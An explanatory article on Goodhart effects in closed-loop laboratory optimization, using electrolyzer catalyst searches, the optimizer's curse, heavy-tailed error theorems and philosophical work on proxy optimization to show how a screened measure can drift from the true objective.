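# Proxy Objectives and Goodhart Effects in Automated Experimental Optimization

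## From a laboratory goal to a single number

A self-driving laboratory runs experiments with little human intervention. Software chooses an experiment, automated equipment carries it out and measures the result, and the software uses that result to choose the next experiment. This cycle is usually called closed-loop optimization. Chemists and materials scientists use it to search for catalysts, battery electrolytes, solar-cell films and reaction conditions, mostly because there are far more possible recipes than anyone could test by hand. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes one such laboratory, the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots mix powders, bake them and scan the products with X-rays overnight, at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher.

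The algorithm optimizes a number, such as the yield of a reaction or the brightness of a film. Experimenters use this number as a proxy for something they care about but cannot measure in time, such as whether a catalyst will last for years. The true objective is what the experimenters want, whether or not they can measure it. The proxy and the true objective normally rise together at first, which is why the experimenters chose the proxy. Selecting on the proxy can weaken or even reverse this relation, which is called the Goodhart effect.

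Goodhart (1984) argued in *Problems of Monetary Management* that a statistical regularity collapses once a government relies on it for control. The paper, on British monetary policy, goes back to a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) traces the idea to Goodhart's earlier work with Andrew Crockett, which had found a fairly stable relationship between the money supply and later changes in output and prices. The popular wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Catalysts do not change their behavior in response to a target, as banks do, so when a measure stops tracking the goal in a laboratory, the cause must be different.

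### One turn of the loop

*Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) illustrates the loop with carbon nanotube growth. The furnace has four settings: ethylene pressure, hydrogen pressure, the amount of water vapor, and temperature. A recipe, x, is one choice of all four. The loop searches for recipes that raise the growth rate, y, which software extracts from the way laser light scatters off the growing tubes.

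A campaign begins with some initial samples, ideally spread over the allowed range, and each one yields a pair (x, y). The software fits a surrogate model to these pairs, which is a statistical model that predicts y for untested recipes. The standard choice is a Gaussian process. For any recipe, it gives a predicted mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near recipes the laboratory has already measured and large far from them. Both figures depend on the assumption that neighboring recipes give similar results. The software usually estimates from the data how close two recipes must be to count as neighbors.

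Then comes a rule for choosing the next recipe. A recipe can deserve a trial because the model predicts a good result there (exploiting) or because the model has little idea what will happen (exploring). Pure exploiting tends to get stuck on the first decent peak, and pure exploring never climbs one. A common compromise is expected improvement:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\; f(x) - y_{\text{best}}\}\big]$$

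Here f(x) is the underlying response at x and y_best is the best result so far. For a Gaussian prediction with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected improvement is (μ − y_best)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (μ − y_best)/σ, and Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution and density. Suppose the best growth rate so far is 10 in some unit. The model predicts 10.5 for recipe A, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 9 for recipe B, with a standard deviation of 3. The expected improvement is about 0.54 for A and 0.76 for B, so the rule picks B, even though B will probably be worse than the current best.

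The equipment runs recipe B, the instrument measures the result, the software adds the new pair to the data and refits the model, and the cycle repeats. In the nanotube work, about 100 such experiments were enough to find conditions for fast growth. This procedure is called Bayesian optimization. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, recommends it for functions that take minutes or hours to evaluate and have fewer than 20 continuous inputs. Much of bench chemistry fits this description.

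The model treats each measurement as y = f(x) + ε, where ε is random noise with an average of zero. Over enough repeated measurements the noise averages out, leaving f, the average reading. None of these equations has a symbol for the true objective. If the reading is consistently a poor guide to what the experimenters want, more data only makes the model's estimate of the average reading more precise. Wakabayashi and Otsuka write that the algorithm can only optimize the quantity it receives, and that defining that quantity is sometimes more important than the choice of algorithm.

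In *ChemOS*, Roch, Häse and colleagues (2020) tested their software for running such loops on a toy problem: mixing a target green from five dyed solutions, one of which was already green. The score was the distance between the mixture's color code, as read by a sensor, and the target's. Within 25 experiments the loop arrived at a recipe of 43.6% green, 30.0% blue, 19.6% yellow and 6.8% orange, which neither the sensor nor the human eye could distinguish from the target. The recipe scored very well, but somebody making the color by the ton would probably prefer fewer ingredients, which the score did not take into account.

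### From an electrolyzer to a voltage

The results matter more in hydrogen production, where an electrolyzer splits water with electricity, than they do for a green dye. In the proton-exchange-membrane type, an acidic polymer membrane separates the electrodes, and conditions on the oxygen-making side are so corrosive that practical devices depend almost entirely on oxides of two scarce metals, iridium and ruthenium. Jenewein, Habib Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *AI-guided high-throughput discovery of iridium- and ruthenium-free palladium-oxide catalysts*, report a closed-loop search at the company Lila Sciences for a replacement. Their platform screened 2,942 metal-oxide catalysts and scored them on stability as well as activity, which few such searches do.

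A buyer wants a stack of electrolyzer cells that makes cheap hydrogen for years. H2NEW, a US research consortium on electrolyzers, gives the 2026 targets for a membrane stack as 3 amperes per square centimeter at 1.8 volts, 80,000 hours of life, $100 per kilowatt, and half a milligram of precious metal per square centimeter. The corresponding status figures are 2 amperes at 1.9 volts, 40,000 hours, $450, and 3 milligrams. EPRI's *Water Electrolyzer Stack Degradation* gives an expected stack life of seven to ten years.

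Even these lifetimes are partly calculated. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Technical Targets for Liquid Alkaline Electrolyzer Stacks and Systems*, which cover a related technology, define the end of life as a 10% rise in voltage and derive the lifetime from an average degradation rate. An allowed rise of 0.19 volts, at 3.2 millivolts per thousand hours, gives about 60,000 hours. The same calculation with H2NEW's status figures for membrane stacks (0.19 volts at 4.8 millivolts per thousand hours) gives just under 40,000 hours, which matches the lifetime in its table. Unless someone has run a stack to the end of its life, such a figure depends on the degradation rate staying constant.

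A catalyst search cannot build stacks, so it evaluates a single material instead of the device, by how readily the material drives the oxygen reaction and how slowly it dissolves. This leaves out the membrane, the porous layer that carries water and gas, the polymer that binds the catalyst, the switching on and off, and the price. *Keys to Unravel the Stability/Durability Issues of Platinum-Group-Metal Catalysts* stresses that a device with all these components degrades in a much more complicated way than a simple laboratory cell. *Dissolution-redeposition dynamics as a universal restructuring mechanism of electrocatalysts* adds that the operating voltage largely governs stability in devices. Durability therefore depends on where the material sits and the load it is under, as well as on the material itself.

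To measure the property in the laboratory, the Lila team deposits the oxide as a thin film, puts it in sulfuric acid at room temperature and passes 10 milliamperes per square centimeter through it for ten minutes. A commercial device has to carry 200 to 300 times that current density for a few hundred thousand times as long.

The acid matters too. In *On the limitations in assessing stability of oxygen evolution catalysts*, Knöppel, Möckl and colleagues (2021) counted the oxygen molecules that one commercial iridium oxide produced for every iridium atom it lost. The count was about 60,000 over five minutes in a small flow cell with dilute sulfuric acid, and almost five orders of magnitude higher over several days in a device-type cell that ran on pure water. In the flow cell, changing the amount of catalyst, the flow rate or the iridium already in solution made little difference, while weaker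 acid tripled the count. Feeding acid to the device-type cell lowered its count by more than two orders of magnitude, to roughly the flow cell's level. They estimate that the catalyst's half-life is about 150 years in the water-fed device and several days in the acid-fed one. They attribute the discrepancy mainly to the inside of a real device being less acidic than people had assumed, and to the catalyst stabilizing over longer runs than the laboratory test allows.

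The test is pessimistic here, and it does not seem to underrate every catalyst by the same factor. A uniform factor would preserve the ranking, so it would not affect the optimizer. Earlier work by the same group, however, found a gap of about three orders of magnitude for ruthenium oxide. That comparison is rough because it relies on end-of-life data from someone else's electrolyzer, but a factor that differs a hundredfold between materials could easily reverse a close ranking.

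During the ten minutes, the instrument records a voltage. The quantity of interest is the overpotential, the extra voltage beyond the theoretical minimum for making oxygen. Electrical resistance in the cell also adds to the reading, and so can gas bubbles that block the surface or an insulating layer that forms on the support under the film. *Disentangling the Pitfalls of Rotating Disk Electrode-Based OER Stability Assessment* discusses the bubbles and the insulating layer, either of which can raise the voltage and make the catalyst appear to be failing. To assess stability, the Lila platform measured the metal in each film by X-ray fluorescence before and after the test. This method has a detection limit and cannot easily quantify traces of indium and manganese in a film that is nearly all palladium. Only 1,125 of the 2,942 catalysts had both an overpotential under 0.9 volts and a metal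 loss that the instrument could measure.

Finally, software reduces the recording to a single number. For activity, that number is the overpotential after ten minutes. To compare films before and after a stress test, the team took the median of the last tenth of each voltage trace. Both methods discard the shape of the curve, so a voltage that has leveled off and one that is still rising slowly can produce the same number.

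Long tests on a few finalists give some idea of how much was lost in reducing the goal to a single number. The best catalysts without precious metals, cobalt-rich oxides with some zirconium, reached 0.55 volts and then failed in under four hours. The palladium films are more instructive because their ten-minute figures were so similar. Plain palladium oxide, a version with nickel and tantalum, and a version with indium and manganese all started near 0.45 volts. Plain palladium oxide crossed 0.5 volts after about 200 hours and the nickel-tantalum film after about 470, while the indium-manganese film stayed below 0.5 volts for more than 1,000. Ruthenium oxide had the best ten-minute figure of the group, 0.41 volts, but started to peel off its support at 615 hours. Even 1,000 hours is only a fortieth of the 40,000-hour stack lifetime, and the tests ran at a two-hundredth of the stack's current.

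### Why the number is fast, and why there is only one

The Lila team could not have run the long test on every catalyst. At 1,000 hours each, testing all 2,942 would take 336 years in one test cell, or seven years in 48 cells. The quick screen tested about 240 a week. Slow tests also delay feedback. A result that arrives after 22 hours can guide the next batch, but one that takes six weeks arrives too late. Tests in real devices cost even more. With a fixed budget, every slow measurement displaces many quick ones, so a campaign that uses only the right measurement may try too few recipes to find anything.

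Expected improvement subtracts the best result so far from a prediction, so the algorithm needs a single number that ranks any two results. An active but fragile material cannot be ranked against a sluggish but tough one until somebody decides how many millivolts are equivalent to a microgram of lost metal. That decision produces a scalar objective, the number that the optimizer has to raise or lower. Multi-objective methods postpone the decision by looking for the best available trade-offs, but most of them still maximize one number, the size of the region that those trade-offs cover.

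### What the performance figures measure

Builders of self-driving laboratories usually argue for them by comparing the algorithm with a reference strategy, most often random sampling, on the same problem. *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the two standard metrics for this comparison.

$$\mathrm{AF} = \frac{n_{\text{ref}}}{n_{\text{AL}}}, \qquad \mathrm{EF}(n) = \frac{y_{\text{AL}}(n)}{y_{\text{ref}}(n)}$$

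The acceleration factor AF is the number of experiments the reference strategy needs to reach a chosen value of y, divided by the number the algorithm needs. The enhancement factor EF compares the best values of y that the two have found after n experiments each. In the literature that Adesiji and colleagues reviewed, acceleration factors range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. Enhancement factors for the measured property itself lie between 1 and 2. They peak around 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable setting, after which random sampling gradually catches up.

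That is good evidence that the algorithms raise y efficiently. But both formulas depend only on y and the number of experiments, so neither factor would change if the true objective were replaced by a different one, or even by its opposite. One benchmark in the review used 2,121 catalyst compositions for the same oxygen reaction and found that an algorithm could locate the most active ones with up to 20 times fewer experiments than random sampling. That factor would be the same if all of those catalysts dissolved within hours. Where the highest values of y belong to bad catalysts, a higher acceleration factor means that the algorithm finds bad catalysts sooner.

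In *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, Volk and Abolhasani (2024) propose a longer list: degree of autonomy, the platform's operational lifetime, throughput, precision, material usage, the range of conditions the platform can reach, and optimization efficiency. Precision here means the scatter between repeated measurements, so a misleading test can still be very precise. Volk and Abolhasani come closest to the true objective under material usage, where they ask for data on whether a process scales up, where relevant. Studies often fail to report even these metrics. Of the seventeen they surveyed, 65% did not compare their algorithm with anything, and 71% gave no data on precision.

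In one comparison of search strategies, Jenewein and colleagues counted how many families of materials each strategy had to try before it had a 90% chance of picking one with palladium. The count was 10 for a fixed rule that searches for rare high performers, 11 for their own system, and 18 for both random search and standard Bayesian optimization. They point out that reaching palladium does not make any particular palladium oxide a good catalyst. For evidence of catalyst quality, they refer to another comparison, scored on measured overpotential and metal loss, in which their system performed best. Those measurements come from the screening, whereas the evidence that the indium-manganese film lasts comes from the 1,000-hour test, which neither comparison included.

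## How a measure and a goal come apart under optimization

The ten-minute voltage in the Lila search separated the cobalt oxides from the palladium films but could not rank the palladium films by how long they lasted. A measure often tracks the goal across a whole population of candidates but not among the few that score highest, where an optimizer spends much of its budget.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a measure and a goal diverge under optimization. It uses a simple model of optimization that keeps every candidate whose measure M exceeds a threshold and discards the rest. Raising the threshold increases search pressure, as does keeping the best of a thousand candidates instead of the best of ten.

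### Four forms of the effect

In the regressional form, the measure M equals the goal plus a random error. Candidates with a very high M tend to have both a good true value and a favorable error, so their true value is predictably lower than their M. If a thousand catalyst films are about equally active, the one with the best measured voltage probably had electrical contacts that happened to seat well. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable for any inexact measure.

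The extremal form appears when selection pushes candidates into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Suppose a chemist tracks how quickly the starting material disappears, because that is easier to measure than the amount of product. Between 60 and 90°C nearly all of it turns into product, so the rate of disappearance and the amount of product rise together. An optimizer allowed to search up to 150°C will settle there, because the starting material disappears fastest at that temperature, mostly by turning into tar. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change in regime, because a different process has taken over. In a related case, model insufficiency, the process stays the same, but the chemist has fitted a straight line to a curve that looks straight only between 60 and 90°C.

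The causal form depends on an intervention. Among films of equal thickness, a lower voltage indicates a better material. If the software can also set the thickness, it can lower the voltage by depositing more of the same material, which makes voltage a less reliable measure of material quality. The thickness need not be extreme, and no amount of data on equally thick films would have revealed the problem. This form matters more in a self-driving laboratory than in screening an existing chemical library, because the laboratory makes its own samples, so every experiment is an intervention.

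The adversarial form requires a second agent that has its own goal, knows about the measure, and acts on that knowledge. For example, if a buyer accepts catalyst powders based on a ten-minute test, the supplier may learn to make powders that last just long enough to pass. A chemical sample is not such an agent, and neither is a Bayesian optimizer, whose only target is the number the experimenters gave it. Manheim and Garrabrant use the example of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras.

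These forms often occur together, but distinguishing them helps because they need different remedies. For example, repeating a measurement reduces random error but does not help with tar.

### The best of a hundred candidates

The regressional form is simple enough to calculate. Suppose each candidate has a true value U and the measurement adds an independent error e, so that M = U + e. If U and e both follow a standard normal distribution, M has a standard deviation of √2 and a correlation of 0.71 with U, which many experimenters would be happy with.

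According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51. The best M of 100 candidates therefore averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. The winner's expected true value follows from

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid M] = \frac{\sigma_U^2}{\sigma_U^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, M$$

where σ_U and σ_e are the standard deviations of the true value and the error. Here the fraction is one half, so the winner's true value averages about 1.77.

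| Candidates tried | Winner's reading | Winner's true value | Best true value in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The gap between the winner's measured value, M, and its true value, U, grows from 1.77 to 2.29 as the search expands from 100 to 1,000 candidates. The winner's true value rises by the same amount, because the error and the true value contribute equally to M. The larger search therefore still finds a better candidate. Among the top 1% of candidates by M, however, the correlation between M and U is only about 0.30, so M is not much use for choosing between finalists.

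*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this disappointment in decision analysis, where a committee might choose the project with the highest estimated value. With three options of identical value and unbiased estimates, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. With ten options, the average shortfall is 1.54. Separation between the options reduces the shortfall less than the paper first reported. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revises the shortfall from 0.22 to 0.54, even though the best option is chosen 73% of the time.

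*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a two-step proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its disappointment, the estimate minus the true value, is therefore at least as large as the estimation error for the truly best option. That error averages zero because the estimates are unbiased and which option is truly best does not depend on them. The proof does not require an adaptive algorithm, so it also applies to a person who picks the highest result from a list.

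Smith and Winkler recommend combining estimates with a prior expectation, which pulls extreme estimates toward ordinary ones. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. A Gaussian process partly addresses this by pulling a reading that is high by chance toward the value predicted from neighboring recipes. But it cannot remove an error that inflates a recipe's reading every time, for example because the recipe makes thicker films.

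### When further search stops helping

Normally distributed errors do limited harm because very large ones are rare. A larger search can do worse than a smaller one when some readings carry artifacts, which are signals from the instrument or from contamination. Suppose one reading in a thousand has an artifact that is far larger than any real difference between candidates and varies widely in size. With 100 candidates, there is a 90% chance that no artifact appears, and the winner's true value averages about 1.60 instead of 1.77. With 1,000 candidates, that chance drops to 37% and the average to 0.84. With 10,000, a candidate with an artifact almost always wins, so the winner is on average no better than one picked at random.

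More generally, the effect of selection on the goal depends on the tail of the error distribution. An error has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a large value falls more slowly than any exponential. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies what happens to the goal as selection on M becomes stricter, for errors that are independent of the goal. With a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an exponential error, the goal rises to a plateau, after which further selection neither improves nor worsens it. With a power-law error, which has a heavy tail, the goal rises, then declines, and eventually returns to the average it would have without selection.

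The decline occurs even though the error is independent of the goal. It happens because a poor candidate needs a larger error than a good one to reach the threshold, and under a power law, the larger the required error, the further the actual error tends to exceed it. Among the candidates that pass, the poor ones therefore tend to have the highest readings.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive from this a rough warning that, if the overall correlation between measure and goal is ρ, keeping a smaller fraction of candidates than √(ρ⁻² − 1) can be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.99 would justify keeping the top 14%, but keeping only the top 1% would require 0.99995. By this rule, a correlation of 0.71 would not justify any selection, yet choosing the best of a thousand helped in the normal example, which had exactly that correlation. The correlation alone is therefore not enough to determine how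 far it is safe to search.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two more general results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error has a sufficiently heavy tail and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average goal among the selected candidates returns to the unselected average as selection gets stronger. If the error's tail is very light and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal grows without bound. Both results assume that the error is independent of the goal, and the second can fail otherwise. In their example, only mediocre candidates, with true values between −1 and 1, have noisy readings, and all others have exact ones. The noise is normal and averages zero for every candidate. Under strong selection, the winners all come from the mediocre group, so their true value cannot exceed 1, although better candidates exist.

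Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and work through two cases. In one of them, the goal G and the error ξ are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. For a high threshold m,

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\, m$$

They prove that if the goal varies more than the error (a > b), the goal keeps rising without limit, while its correlation with M among the selected candidates shrinks to zero. They call this benign. The condition is stricter than necessary, because the goal rises whenever a + c is positive. In the calculation with 100 candidates, for example, a and b were equal and c was zero, and the formula gives the same one half as before. The sum a + c is also the covariance between M and G, so if it is negative, M was already a bad proxy before selection.

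In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case, the goal follows an exponential distribution and the error a power law, and candidates with a low goal tend to have large errors. As the threshold rises, the average goal falls toward zero, its lowest possible value, which is worse than picking at random. Something similar could happen with a catalyst film that exposes fresh surface as it crumbles, and so looks more active the faster it falls apart. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed this one distribution to show that such a collapse is possible. It doesn't show that every heavy-tailed error produces one, and in their example a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster.

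None of these works measured the errors of a laboratory instrument. A detector with a maximum reading cannot, strictly speaking, have heavy-tailed errors, but in practice a few errors much larger than the real differences between candidates are enough to have the same effect. A gas bubble or a contaminated vial can produce errors that large, though electronic noise rarely does.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply the tail results to general-purpose AI. They argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, that a reversal is plausibly the default under strong optimization, and that optimization therefore needs a limit. The claim about the default goes further than the theorems, which give conditions for a reversal but do not show how often real errors meet them. In a laboratory, researchers can also usually put some of the top-scoring candidates through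 the slow test to see whether their true value is still rising. Predicting the breaking point remains difficult, however, because a small trial will probably miss the rare large errors that matter most.

Further search can also do harm without measurement error, if the relation reverses outside the range where people have checked it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which the outcome improves with the size of a treatment up to a peak and then declines. A model that passes the usual checks for accuracy and stability recommends the largest treatment available. If the peak is at nine-tenths of the range, the model predicts 95% of the best possible outcome, but the actual outcome is zero.

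A closed loop would expose that mistake, because it would run the recommended experiment and measure the result. But a wrong assumption about how the reading relates to the true objective can go undetected for the whole campaign.

The initial data are not much help in predicting such trouble. *From Prediction to Action* (2023), which searched for the stiffest double perovskites, a family of crystals, found that naive estimates of how well a search will perform typically fail, partly because the initial data contain too few extreme cases. The same shortage affects any check of a proxy on early samples. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that a proxy needs to be validated under the selection it will guide, but adds that not every proxy is harmful.

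### The dispute over what is wrong with proxies

Philosophers have recently debated whether optimizing a proxy is bad and, if so, why. Nguyen calls the replacement of a richer value by a simplified metric "value capture", and objects that the metric distorts the value. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth agrees that something goes wrong but finds this explanation incomplete, because every proxy leaves something out by definition and some are useful anyway. Neth therefore asks when maximizing a proxy leads to worse outcomes.

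Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell developed a model with AI systems in mind. In it, the world has several valuable features, and increasing any of them uses limited resources. The proxy includes only some of these features. Maximizing the proxy eventually drives all the others to their minimum, because any resources still used on them could go toward the features in the proxy.

Neth illustrates this with two features, x and y, which could be the activity and durability of a catalyst. The true value is x + y, and the budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with neither feature below zero. The highest true value within this budget is about 6.64, with both features at about 3.32. Maximizing x alone leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of about 4.25. This is a loss from a starting point of 3 for each feature, where the total is 6, but a small gain from 2 for each, where the total is 4.

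Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell claimed that optimizing a proxy eventually does damage if a mathematical condition, compactness, is met. It requires that, for any given level of true value, the feasible states that reach this level form a closed and bounded set. Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it holds in the two-feature example, where the person who started at 2 and 2 ended up better off, since y could not fall below zero. It is too strong because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can do damage in those cases too.

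Neth offers two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance requires that every best affordable state keep at least one neglected feature above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then misses the best states, though it may still improve on the starting point. Actual Balance is more demanding, requiring that some neglected feature start above its minimum and that every affordable state that minimizes this feature be worse than the starting point. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leads to a state worse than the starting point.

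The difference between the two conditions matters in the laboratory. Most random mixtures of metal oxides neither work well nor last. A search that starts with them has little durability to lose, so Actual Balance probably fails, and even a crude measure of activity can lead to an improvement. A team that tunes commercial iridium oxide for activity has far more durability to lose.

Neth acknowledges that the results hold only in the long run, once the search has converged on the proxy's maximum. A campaign of 100 experiments usually stops well before then. Also, until the budget is used up, a change such as a purer ingredient may improve both activity and durability. The model explains why neglected properties should eventually suffer under unlimited optimization, but it does not predict how soon.

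### Recognizing the effect in a laboratory

Many laboratory disappointments have causes other than Goodhart effects. Measurement noise on its own is not a Goodhart effect. Unbiased readings of randomly chosen films are on average neither too high nor too low, but choosing films for their readings introduces bias. Measuring the selected film again gives a less biased figure, as long as the error was random and the film has not changed.

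A trade-off between activity and lifetime is not in itself a Goodhart effect. If a team measures both and decides to accept 200 fewer hours of lifetime for a 20-millivolt improvement in activity, it knows what it is giving up. The trade-off contributes to a Goodhart effect when the team also uses activity as a proxy for lifetime, and lifetime declines among the most active catalysts without anyone noticing.

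In other cases the experimenters chose the wrong goal, as in the search for a green dye, which ignored cost. Nobody had reason to expect a relation between color and cost, so selection could not have weakened one. The first recipe to match the color could have had as many unnecessary ingredients as the last.

A search can also settle on the wrong answer because it has not sampled the right places. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, simulated Bayesian optimization with five adjustable settings and a known true objective. The model's prediction errors leveled off while the region it rated best remained away from the true optimum. In 19 runs that they selected for closer study, the model rated a broad, easily reached region above a narrow, remote one that was better on average. A few true observations at well-chosen new points corrected or reduced the error. Better search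 reduces this kind of error because it comes from poor exploration, whereas a Goodhart effect grows as the search optimizes the measure harder.

This suggests testing whether the gap between measure and goal grows with search pressure. A team that has measured both for many candidates can often do this without new experiments. It draws many random batches of 10, then of 100, and so on, and picks the candidate with the best reading in each batch. For each batch size, it then compares the picks' average reading with their average true value. If the gap stays constant, the likely cause is a fixed bias in the measurement. If the gap grows, selection is contributing to it. The gap also grew in the harmless normal example, so the team judges how serious the problem is by the picks' average true value. Further search is useless once that value levels off and harmful once it falls.

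Searches that don't use an adaptive algorithm, such as random or grid search, can have the same problem when they keep only the best result. In a simulation of a content recommender, El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 random settings and scored each with a measure that underestimated how strongly past recommendations shape a user's taste. Across all settings, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. However, the setting with the highest measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best setting in the sample scored 56,539.

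If random search produces the same failure, the causes are the measure and the practice of keeping the best result. A fair comparison needs a random search larger than the adaptive one, because at the median acceleration factor of 6 that Adesiji and colleagues found, it takes about 600 random experiments to reach the same measured value as 100 adaptive ones. If even the larger random search would almost certainly have missed the failure, the algorithm's way of searching is part of the cause. This can happen, for example, when the failure lies in a narrow region that the algorithm reached through a series of improvements.

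## Catalysts optimized for activity and the problem of stability

A catalyst search limited to one quick measurement usually measures activity. For the oxygen reaction in an electrolyzer, high activity means a low overpotential, which is the extra voltage needed beyond the theoretical 1.23 volts. Stability depends largely on dissolution, in which metal atoms leave the solid and enter the acid as ions. The chemistry suggests that the two properties are linked, and that a search for low overpotential may favor less stable catalysts.

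### One surface process with two results

The catalyst's surface makes oxygen gas by taking up water, removing the hydrogen and joining the oxygen atoms in pairs. Sometimes one or both of these atoms come from the oxide itself. According to *Inter‐relationships between Oxygen Evolution and Iridium Dissolution Mechanisms*, losing them leaves gaps in the oxide, which water molecules or oxygen atoms from deeper in the solid then fill. This rearranges the surface each time and can help metal atoms dissolve. It happens most in amorphous oxides, which have no regular crystal structure. Water can sit between their atoms, so a larger volume of the material takes part in the reaction, which makes these oxides more active but also less stable.

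*The stability number as a metric for electrocatalyst stability benchmarking* gives the example of iridium perovskites, crystals that combine iridium with cheaper metals. The cheaper metals leach out and leave behind an amorphous iridium oxide that is highly active but unstable. Such a material would score well on a quick activity test because it has already begun to decompose.

However, the ratio of dissolution to activity varies between catalysts. *Dissolution-redeposition dynamics as a universal restructuring mechanism of electrocatalysts* reports that iridium dissolution and oxygen evolution share intermediate steps, but that the amount of dissolution depends strongly on the catalyst's structure. Some oxides exchange their own oxygen much more slowly than others. A catalyst could therefore be active and still dissolve slowly, but only experiments can establish how far dissolution can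 be reduced while keeping the catalyst active.

### Five rounds of ruthenium oxides

In *Stable acidic oxygen-evolving catalyst discovery through mixed accelerations*, Bai, Li and colleagues searched ruthenium oxides for stable catalysts that produce oxygen in acid. Ruthenium oxide is cheaper than iridium oxide and very active, but it dissolves too quickly in acid. The team mixed ruthenium with one or two of 42 other elements and measured the overpotential at 10 milliamperes per square centimeter. They then ran the samples below 250 millivolts at the same current density for two hours and measured what percentage of the ruthenium had dissolved.

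The campaign had 379 experiments, with 350 in five rounds and 29 repeats to check reproducibility. Each round used a different method to choose recipes.

| How the round chose recipes | Experiments | Median overpotential | Median ruthenium dissolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruthenium plus one other element | 100 | 206 mV | 0.72% |
| Random mixtures with two other elements | 50 | 400 mV | too few samples |
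| Human intuition | 50 | 225 mV | 1.74% |
| Model of activity | 50 | 171 mV | 0.79% |
| Model of stability | 100 | not reported | 0.34% |

The stability model predicted two-hour dissolution without a long test of each candidate, using the recipe and about ten minutes of measurements of composition, crystal structure and overpotential. Its predictions were rough, with a correlation of 0.725 with the measured values and an average error of 65%, but they were still good enough to cut the median dissolution by more than half compared with the activity-guided round.

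The activity-guided round was the closest in this campaign to an ordinary activity-only search, and it did surprisingly little damage. Compared with the opening round, it lowered the median overpotential by 35 millivolts, while median dissolution barely changed, from 0.72% to 0.79%. The next round showed, however, that stability could have been considerably better. In Neth's terms, an activity-only search here seems to have missed the best available states without ending up much worse than where it began.

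A mixture of ruthenium, rubidium and nickel needed an overpotential of 140 millivolts, the lowest of any catalyst without iridium. Spectroscopy after 20 hours of operation suggested that its ruthenium had continued to oxidize, which fits its higher dissolution. Bai and colleagues think that alkali metals such as rubidium push ruthenium toward a more oxidized state, which raises activity at first but speeds up decay later. Zinc and zirconium appear to do the reverse. The catalyst with the best balance of activity and stability contained both zinc and zirconium. It needed 194 millivolts and lost 0.046% of its ruthenium in two hours, a twelfth of the loss from plain ruthenium oxide. Selecting between these two catalysts on overpotential alone would favor the rubidium one by 54 millivolts.

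### A law or a tendency

A catalyst can be both less active and less stable than another, although chemists often describe activity and stability as opposed. The recipes that Bai's team picked by intuition had a median overpotential 54 millivolts worse than that of the activity-guided round, and they lost more than twice as much ruthenium to dissolution.

Only samples with overpotentials below 250 millivolts went on to the dissolution test, so the overpotential medians include sluggish catalysts that the dissolution medians leave out. If those catalysts dissolve very slowly, the full set of samples would look more like a trade-off between activity and stability than these medians do. Even so, the figures rule out a strict trade-off among the fairly active catalysts, unless the intuition round's tested samples happened to be unusually active.

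A weaker claim concerns only the best catalysts. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that cannot be improved on one property without loss on another. Bai's team drew a front through the results of the first four rounds and some of the best published ruthenium catalysts, which the team had remade and tested under the same conditions. Seven oxides from the stability-guided round went past this front. The old front therefore reflected how far people had searched among some 47,000 possible combinations of elements, and the real limit lay somewhere beyond it.

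Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Pareto front for high-entropy-alloy catalysts*, come closer to arguing that the trade-off is a law. They calculated the properties of alloys made from up to eight metals and used a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates the best candidates, to improve activity and stability together. Both rose in the early generations, but later gains in activity came with losses in stability, and the Pareto front settled at about the fifteenth generation. They conclude that increasing stability inevitably lowers activity.

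The calculation is good evidence of a limit within one set of ingredients, as far as the calculated quantities represent real catalysts. It treats stability as the energy released when the alloy decomposes in neutral water. That energy does not show how fast the alloy decays, and it does not describe stability in an acidic electrolyzer.

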